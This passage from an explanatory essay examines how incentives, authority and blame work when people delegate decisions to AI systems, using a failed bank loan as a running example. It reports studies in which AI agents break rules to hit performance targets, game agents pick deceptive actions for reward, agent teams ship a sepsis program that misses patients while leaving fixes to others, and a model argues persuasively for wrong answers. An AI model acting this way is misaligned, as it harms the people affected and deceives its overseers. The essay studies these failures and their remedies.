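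| Who has control | Vendor's return on £60,000 | Bank's return on £30,000 | Who invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | £70,000 | £25,000 | Vendor only | £40,000 |
| Bank | £50,000 | £40,000 | Bank only | £20,000 |

If both invested, the joint gain would be £60,000, but neither arrangement leads both to invest. Vendor control is the better of the two because the vendor's investment adds more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general result that, among decisions a contract cannot specify, control should go to the party whose decisions matter most. In some cases the principal should sell the business to the agent. For an AI system, the equivalent of ownership is a broader reward. A program that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's size and reputation, so that an offensive label would reduce its reward even if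 nobody had foreseen that label.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the same theory to AI agents that work inside people's online accounts. The furniture importer might authorise an agent to log in to the bank's website, fill in forms and upload accounts. The importer already has the right to do these things by hand, but may the bank refuse to let software do them? In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform (here, the bank) each invest before they bargain. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The user receives

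*φ*ᵤ = (2*V* + *v*ᵤₐ + *v*ᵤₚ − 2*v*ₐₚ) / 6

where *V* is the net value all three produce together, and each *v* is what a pair could produce without the third party (*u* is the user, *a* the agent's provider and *p* the platform). If the platform has residual control, it can lock the agent out, so *v*ᵤₐ is zero. If the user has control, *v*ᵤₐ is positive. Each extra pound of it raises the user's payoff and the provider's payoff by a sixth of a pound each, and lowers the platform's by a third. Users and providers therefore invest at least as much under user control, and usually more.

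Automated access also creates risks, such as fraud and leaks of private data. The provider can invest to reduce them, but it receives only a third of the benefit. Zhang and Xu therefore propose *certified delegation*, under which a platform may not refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided that the agent meets standards such as keeping audit logs and letting the user revoke its access. They also argue that platform control is better where risks to outsiders are severe. Their basic equations barely support this, because the provider's share of the benefit is a third under both platform and user control, and user control encourages the provider to invest more. The argument depends on something these equations omit, such as a platform's ability to keep out the most dangerous agents.

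### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A contract can also do harm by being precise about only part of a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better, even though test scores are easy to measure. In a related example from George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

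Suppose the officer at the loan desk needs an hour to process a file properly, but only 20 minutes without reading the accounts. In an eight-hour day, the officer can make 8 careful decisions or 24 careless ones. If a careful decision earns the bank £500 on average and a careless one £100, careful work earns £4,000 a day and careless work £2,400. But a bonus for each completed file would pay the officer three times as much for careless work. On a flat salary, an officer who cares even slightly about doing the job well has no reason to skip the accounts.

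The flat salary works because people bring their own motives to a job. A system that learns only from its reward has no such motives, so removing the reward for speed would not make it careful. Designers can still reduce that reward so that it doesn't overwhelm a weaker signal for care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest this for self-driving cars, where speed is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers. Language models are closer to the salaried officer because they begin a task with habits from earlier training, though a demanding target may still override those habits.

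*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent given a harmless task and a performance target will break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet the target. Nobody tells the agent to break the rules or tries to trick it. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in which agents playing fictional text games often chose deceptive or harmful actions to increase their reward. The new test is meant to detect agents that understand a rule and break it anyway. Clearer wording of the rule would do little to stop such an agent, because it gives too much weight to the target.

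### Is anyone to blame for what nobody could foresee?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning systems also create a gap in who can be blamed for the results. He groups choice and foresight, the familiar conditions for blame, under control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

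A machine that keeps learning has no such fixed description. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting at great cost. The operator did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not predict it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so they are not necessarily defects. Supervision often can't solve this either, because a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area, for example, is useful where no specialist is there to check it. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such errors.

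The argument is strongest for systems that learn while in use. It applies less well to a scoring model that stays fixed between updates, although the model's builders may still be unable to predict its answer on an unusual file. A more serious weakness is that people can be blamed for taking a general risk even if they did not foresee the particular accident. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without adequate warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait.

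*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) argues that blame for harm caused by AI systems often works as it does in cases without AI. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is to blame for getting into the car. Similarly, the engineers, managers or regulators who made a harmful system possible can be indirectly to blame for what it does. If none of them was at fault, the harm was an accident and there is no gap in responsibility.

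Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap requires that blame is fitting but that nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do something that is possible. This argument does not rule out every kind of gap. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that can be assigned under existing theories and the amount that people strongly feel is due. Such a gap is coherent because those feelings may be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's practical proposal does not depend on the claim that gaps are contradictory. They want designers and regulators to look for *control gaps*, where a system's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and to close them before anyone is hurt.

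In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. By responsibility he means *answerability*, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver would wrong the parents if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. In the loan example, the officer, both reviewers and the vendor's engineers would owe the guarantor an explanation.

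Because of this abundance, the guarantor cannot realistically question everyone, but singling out one person would be arbitrary. Kiener proposes that someone in a suitable position *take* responsibility by declaring that they will answer for the harm. A critic can object that an explanation is not the same as blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they helped to cause, it would be unclear what further purpose blame served, unless their answers revealed a fault. But people who lost savings wouldn't get them back from an explanation, so the question of liability remains.

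Other philosophers consider the group as a whole. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap is either the familiar problem of many people each contributing a little or a question about collective agency. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that an organisation can be culpable as a whole, even when no member's share of the fault is large, if it can grasp moral considerations and apply them to the action in question. AI members cannot provide this understanding, so people must fill the right roles. Blaming the human members as a separate group is not enough because, like a company's left-handed employees, they may have no shared goals or decisions apart from the larger organisation.

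On this view, if the bank removed every person from small-loan decisions, it might no longer be culpable for individual approvals, so it could reduce its responsibility by automating more. But the bank can still be blamed indirectly, because people there chose to remove the staff and it can be culpable for that choice. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, are more doubtful about collective blame. Most accounts of it require members to know that they belong to the group, intend the outcome together and contribute to it, and large hybrid teams may meet none of these conditions. They would put more weight on what members owe one another in the future.

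### What better drafting could fix

The bank can fix the gaps that come from haste or expense. It can decide who reads the accounts, and language models make it cheaper to draft procedures and search them for missing cases. Better records can also make some unverifiable facts verifiable. For example, the bank could require reviewers to note three figures from the accounts and explain how each affected their decision. This would show that they had found the figures in the accounts, but not that they had thought hard about them.

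The bank cannot draft rules that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. It can still name the person who decides when an unforeseen case arises, which takes a much shorter document than listing all such cases. But no choice of who holds this residual control gives everyone the right incentives, because giving the vendor more control encourages it to invest and discourages the bank from investing, while giving the bank more control has the opposite effect. Adding targets for whatever the bank can measure may make the unmeasured work worse.

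Procedures can also settle who must answer for a harm. If they name the manager who will explain failed loans to guarantors, calling on that manager is not arbitrary, and nobody has to volunteer afterward. Statutes can go further and assign the cost of a loss without finding anyone at fault. But neither procedures nor statutes can settle who deserves blame. A clause that made the officer "fully responsible" for errors no officer could detect might oblige the officer to explain or even pay for them, but it would not give the officer the control or foresight that blame requires.

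## If one party has the final say, does the other still check?

Naming someone to decide cases the rules don't cover does not ensure that they will know enough to decide well. The loan officer and both reviewers had the right to refuse the furniture importer's loan, but all three approved it without reading the accounts.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. An organisation can grant formal authority for some decisions but not others, and this authority can include residual control. Someone with formal authority can lack real authority if another person has better information.

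A manager who knows as much as a subordinate can overrule any proposal that doesn't suit her. If she knows much less, she can only accept the proposal, do nothing, or pick another option blindly. Accepting is her best choice as long as the subordinate's proposals usually do her some good. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their theory, managers do it because they know too little, not because they are lazy, and they do it more often when they oversee too many activities or have to decide quickly.

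The manager could instead give the subordinate the formal right to decide. The subordinate would then have more reason to look for good options, because nobody could overrule the choice, but the manager would lose control over which option is chosen. If the manager keeps the right and the two want very different things, the subordinate may withhold information that would help the manager overrule a proposal.

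The loan officer has formal authority over a £400,000 loan. But if the system has processed every figure in the file and the officer has ten minutes to review it, the system has most of the real authority, although nobody decided to give it any. Park points out that a system can also gain real authority by choosing which options to present. If it drafts two versions of a loan, the officer may never think of a third with more collateral.

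### Who should decide, the person or the system?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory to a principal who must give the final say to either a person or an AI system. The principal cares about the quality of the decision and how hard the person works.

To apply their model to the loan desk, suppose the decision is which terms to offer a firm: the amount, the interest rate and the collateral. Refusing the loan is worth zero to everyone. Most combinations of terms would be disastrous, so choosing blindly is worse than refusing. The combination that is best for the bank differs from the one that is best for the officer, perhaps because the officer's brings a larger commission.

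| Package | Value to the bank | Value to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's favourite | *B* | *βb* |
| The officer's favourite | *αB* | *b* |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The numbers *α* and *β*, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how well the two parties' interests agree. If *α* is 0.8, the bank gets 80% of its best possible gain when the officer gets their way.

At first nobody knows which package is which. The system finds out with probability *E*, and then picks the one the bank prefers. The officer finds out with probability *e*, which is also the officer's effort level. The burden of this effort, *g*(*e*), rises faster and faster as *e* increases. The bank first assigns the final say, and the officer then chooses how hard to work. Finally, whoever lacks the final say reports any findings to the other, who can verify them.

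If the system has the final say, it chooses the bank's favourite whenever it finds it. Otherwise it accepts the officer's suggestion, if there is one. The expected payoffs are

Bank: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*
Officer: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

If the officer has the final say, the officer's findings come first and the system is the fallback:

Bank: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*
Officer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*)

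The officer works harder until the benefit of a little more effort no longer exceeds its cost. When the system decides, the officer's effort matters only if the system finds nothing, so the benefit of an extra unit is (1 − *E*)*b*. When the officer decides, extra effort secures *b*, but it replaces a fallback that was already worth *Eβb* on average. If *g*′ is the cost of an extra unit of effort, the two effort levels satisfy

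*g*′(*e*_AI) = (1 − *E*)*b*
*g*′(*e*_H) = (1 − *βE*)*b*

Since *β* is at most 1, the officer works at least as hard with the final say as without it. In both cases, the officer works less as the system improves. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

The bank should give the system the final say if its own payoff is at least as high that way. Dividing both payoffs by *B* and subtracting *E* from each leaves

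(1 − *E*)*α* · *e*_AI ≥ (*α* − *E*) · *e*_H

Each side is what the officer's effort adds for the bank. If *E* is at least *α*, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the system should always decide. Even a fully informed officer's choice would then be worth less to the bank than the system's average result.

With *B* = *b* = 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, an extra unit of effort costs *e*. The officer's effort is therefore 1 − *E* when the system decides and 1 − *βE* when the officer does. Putting these into the rule and simplifying gives

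1 + *αβ* + *αE* ≥ 2*α* + *βE*

When *α* and *β* are equal, this reduces to (1 − *α*)² ≥ 0, which is always true, so the system should have the final say. The officer should have it only if *α* is high and *β* is low enough: the bank does well from the officer's choices, but the officer dislikes the bank's favourite package and will work hard to find something better. Two cases with *E* = 0.4 illustrate this:

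| | *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.8 | *α* = 0.9, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's effort if the system decides | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Officer's effort if the officer decides | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Bank's payoff if the system decides | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| Bank's payoff if the officer decides | 0.672 | 0.800 |

In the first case, giving the officer the final say raises effort by only 0.08, too little to make up for the bank's loss of control. In the second, it raises effort by 0.20, which is enough.

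### When a better system leaves the bank worse off

In the model, a system can also do harm by being moderately good. In the next table, the system has the final say and *α* = 0.8. The last column shows the same calculation with effort twice as costly, which halves the officer's effort at every level of *E*.

| *E* | Officer's effort | Bank's payoff | Bank's payoff if effort costs twice as much |
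|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no system) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.712 | 0.456 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.688 | 0.544 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.728 | 0.664 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.908 | 0.904 |

In the third column, any system with *E* between 0 and 0.75 leaves the bank worse off than having no system, because the officer's effort falls faster than the system can make up for it. Giving the officer the final say doesn't solve this, since the system then has to reach an *E* of 0.8 before the bank gains from it.

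Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer an AI system that is less reliable than the best one available. If the person has the final say, the principal might even choose a system biased towards options that the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI".

The last column shows how much these conclusions depend on the cost of effort. In the original example, an officer working without the system always finds the right information, so the system can only replace work that was already perfect. If effort costs twice as much, an officer working alone finds it half the time, and every improvement in the system helps the bank. The model is therefore a reason for caution where people are already very good at a job, but not a general argument for buying worse software.

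Other assumptions limit it further. In the basic model, the system either finds the bank's favourite package or finds nothing. Unlike the scoring system in the importer's case, it never confidently recommends a bad loan, so an inattentive officer misses good options but has no errors to catch. The model also assumes that the system has exactly the same objectives as the bank, that everyone knows how capable the system is, that the bank cannot pay for effort, and that the officer has no professional pride. Experiments are needed to test whether people really check less when a system is better.

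### Did better software make recruiters careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a program that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and the instructions stated its accuracy. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

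| Help | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate program | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate program | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect program | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes people perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate program scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. The difference in time is much clearer, but recruiters with the 85% program spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no program, so the weaker program seems to have made people more careful, rather than the stronger one making them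 careless.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead points out that the 85% program would have scored 85% if the recruiters had left its recommendations alone, so their changes lowered accuracy by about 11 points. On this view, the bank's best response to an inattentive officer might be to remove the officer from the decision. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the instructions both praised the better program more warmly and gave it a higher accuracy figure, so it is unclear which the recruiters responded to.

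The group with the perfect program had the opposite problem. They knew it was almost always right but still overruled it about 15% of the time, and each of those decisions was a mistake.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated output *automation bias*. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows its incorrect advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than human judgment.

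*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. The participants were 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of similar age and education. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong algorithmic advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

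The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would achieve. People who can do a task themselves have less need to rely on advice. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey and before most people had experience of chatbots.

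People can resist a short written recommendation more easily than a fluent conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first experiment, which involved 123 students, the adviser was OpenAI's since-retired GPT-4.5. It was instructed to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student.

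Students switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if they had seen it give four correct answers, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if all four answers had been wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen a fifth question on which the student was unsure, which made persuasion easier, and had told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The students had still learned from the adviser's record, since they switched much less often when it was worse.

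When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students who never learned the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A third experiment confirmed this, with people who got feedback following helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%, compared with 38% and 48% for people who got none. Students who got feedback could tell that a bad adviser was often wrong but not why, and they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely. These results matter for the loan desk because feedback there is slow. The importer's firm took eight months to fail, and by then the officer could have approved hundreds of other loans.

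The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) focuses on 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement was most needed. The AI model was right on 46 of these and wrong on 76. One form of help based on the model's answers made people much more accurate on the questions the model got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong.

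In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents described similar habits. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and after an agent had succeeded repeatedly. One person asked an agent for a program and looked at only a few of its functions before carrying on. Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because reading every line of a trivial program wastes time. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that even experienced developers use unreliable shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

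*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. A system's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

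### Paying people to check

A bank could try to keep the officer alert with a bonus for correct decisions. Suppose that checking a file costs the officer £5 worth of effort and reveals any mistake the system has made. If the system is wrong on a fraction *q* of files, checking raises the officer's chance of earning the bonus by *q*, so the bonus must be at least £5/*q* to make checking worthwhile.

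| System's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 8% | £62.50 |
| 1% | £500 |
| 0.1% | £5,000 |

The bonus needed to keep a person checking an AI system's work grows without limit as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) attributes this result to Bastani and Cachon, who named it the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes it in a survey of several recent theoretical results. Another result in the survey, by De Véricourt and Gurkan, is that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of how they choose to verify its work.

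*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes auditing people with planted cases. The bank could add to the officer's queue some files with accounts it knows to be false, give each a falsely high score, and pay a bonus for each one the officer catches. If one file in 20 is a plant, a bonus of £100 per catch is enough, however accurate the system is on real files. The officer would also learn at once from the planted files whether a score deserved trust, feedback that the students in the no-feedback experiments lacked. But planted files protect the bank only if they resemble the system's real mistakes, and nobody knows in advance what all of those will look like.

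*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested a related approach, offering bonuses in cases where human judgement was likely to add the most. The bonuses improved the combined results of people and AI, but they also increased mental strain, so people completed fewer tasks. They sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better. Rewarding people for disagreeing with a system can therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

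### When everyone leaves it to someone else

The two reviewers at the loan desk had a different problem, because each relied on the other as well as on the system. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to act less because others could act. In an experiment published in 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

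*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of only AI agents. In the main task, agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but discharging a patient with sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating even 27 people would have brought the average to $1,445.

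Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. They usually ran each arrangement about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's average safety score was about 59 points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to about 16 more missed cases in a group of 28 sepsis patients. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

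To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was missing patients. An agent noticed this in only about 27% of the ordinary team runs across the five models. Agents that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Some said that another agent should deal with it, some argued that it did not need fixing, and others ignored it and signed off their own part.

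Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the gap, but it isn't proof, because the researchers randomly assigned only the team structures, not which agents tested and fixed the program.

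They then tried several remedies. The table gives the change in safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | +59 | +36 | +35 |
| Group chat | +54 | +16 | −3 |
| Written safety specification | +54 | +16 | +7 |
| Named safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 |
| Safety lead and specification | +84 | +29 | +36 |

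Group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but had no effect for Opus 4.6. Reviews by the manager, other coders or separate reviewers did not close it, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety also did not close it, a failure that resembles the bank's double signature.

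The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe and allowed to change any file. The role therefore combined formal and real authority. The project manager had formal authority over the team but could not edit files and depended on the coders to notice problems, so instructing the coders to report their concerns to the manager achieved little. An ordinary coder could run the program and see that it was failing, but had no clear right to change someone else's work. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because agents that interfere wherever they like can also cause harm.

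The written specification barely changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, but it made them choose more cautious settings in their own parts. The combination was the most reliable remedy, perhaps because it ensured that some agent looked at the whole program and also made every agent more careful with its own part.

The results were weaker on another task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, and differences in testing and fixing explained much less of the results. A model's good behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, therefore does not reliably predict how a team will behave on another. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

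No people took part in these experiments, so the findings apply only partly to hybrid teams. The gap in coverage comes from dividing the work, so it can also occur in teams that include people. If eight members each own one part, nobody is responsible for the whole. A hybrid team could copy the remedy by naming one member to test the complete result and letting that member change any part of it. At the loan desk, one reviewer would be responsible for reading the accounts and would have the power to stop the loan.

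However, people and AI agents may fail to act for different reasons. The officer in the economic model saves effort, and a human employee may also fear blame or a quarrel with a colleague. The agents in the experiment had none of these reasons but still stayed silent, perhaps because their training had taught them to keep to their instructions. They also shared a single goal, unlike agents that work for different users. A one-line instruction may therefore be enough to make an AI agent check the whole program every time. A human safety lead who finds nothing wrong for months is likely to start checking less, like the people in the interviews. An AI safety lead will not get bored, but it cannot answer for the result, so a person must still hold the role responsibility for appointing it and acting on what it finds.

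## How are shares of blame worked out after a failure?

After the importer's loan failed, the bank would want to know how much of the blame belonged to the officer, the reviewers and the scoring system. Most people answer such questions by intuition, which psychologists study with invented cases. Computer scientists have proposed formulas that calculate shares of blame from a description of the failure. Their results often differ from intuition and from one another.

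### Does an AI partner attract blame or deflect it?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments about lending, with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that had made a mistake while processing loans. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a colleague, chosen at random. Participants rated the person's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, without being told which member had caused the mistake.

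| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person rated | With AI partner | With human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Falsified finances and oversized loans | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | | Wrong file numbers, so others worked overtime | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
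| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4, observer's view | 601 across both versions | Discriminatory lending | An employee, Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, participant's view | | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

Participants held the person about 10 points more responsible when the partner was an AI system. They did this even when judging themselves, although people usually try to deflect blame. The seriousness of the harm made no clear difference.

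Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to act. In the second study, participants rated the person's relative autonomy 17.6 points higher when the partner was an AI system. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility, so autonomy accounts for about 5.3 of the 12.2-point average difference. Two other explanations did not account for the effect. The third study tested whether working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and so prompts them to own up to mistakes, and the fourth tested whether people blame an AI system less because they think it has less of a mind.

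The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers measured autonomy but did not vary it, and they asked about it after the responsibility question. Participants who had just put most of the responsibility on the person may have described the person as more independent to justify their answer.

All four studies used imagined lending scenarios, and the researchers did not preregister them (publish their plans before collecting data). The sliders also left out the vendor and the bank. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the stories gave no reason to favour either member. But Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause a mistake without deserving blame for it, and a participant who agreed would have good reason to put more of the blame on the person.

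Other experiments have found that people assign part of the blame to AI systems. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. The driver's AI assistant, which gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, was either on or off. If the cars crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale when the assistant was on than when it was off, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. If the driver avoided the crash, they held the two about equally responsible for that. The assistant therefore received more credit than blame, although participants mostly described it as a tool.

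In a follow-up with 194 people, an ordinary warning device replaced the AI assistant, and switching it on did not increase the device's share of responsibility. Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility only when AI is involved. The results support this well for the assistant but less well for the driver. The driver's average rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, compared with 28 with the AI assistant, and the smaller follow-up was less able to detect a real effect.

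These results and those of the lending experiments can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had a working assistant with one who effectively had none, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Suppose people gave a loan officer 100% of the blame for a mistake made alone, 60% for one made with an AI partner and 50% for one made with a colleague. The AI partner would reduce the officer's blame compared with working alone, but increase it compared with working with a colleague.

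Blame also depends on whether people know who made the mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could take over. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and every story ended with a pedestrian's death. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, about equally whether it was a person or a machine.

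In other stories, the main driver headed towards the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants rated the machine about 17 points less responsible than the person in the first experiment and 13 points less in the second. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 for responsibility when its backup was a person but 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable does not explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

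At the loan desk, too, both the system and the people failed. The people's blame may also depend on whether they agreed with the system. In *When Humans Collaborate with AI*, Gill, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and student grading. People who overrode the AI system's assessment got more blame for bad outcomes, and more credit for good ones, than people who followed it. But a loan officer who refuses a loan rarely gets credit for avoiding a loss, because nobody sees what would have happened. Agreeing with the score is therefore safer for the officer, even when the officer has doubts.

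### The moral crumple zone

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

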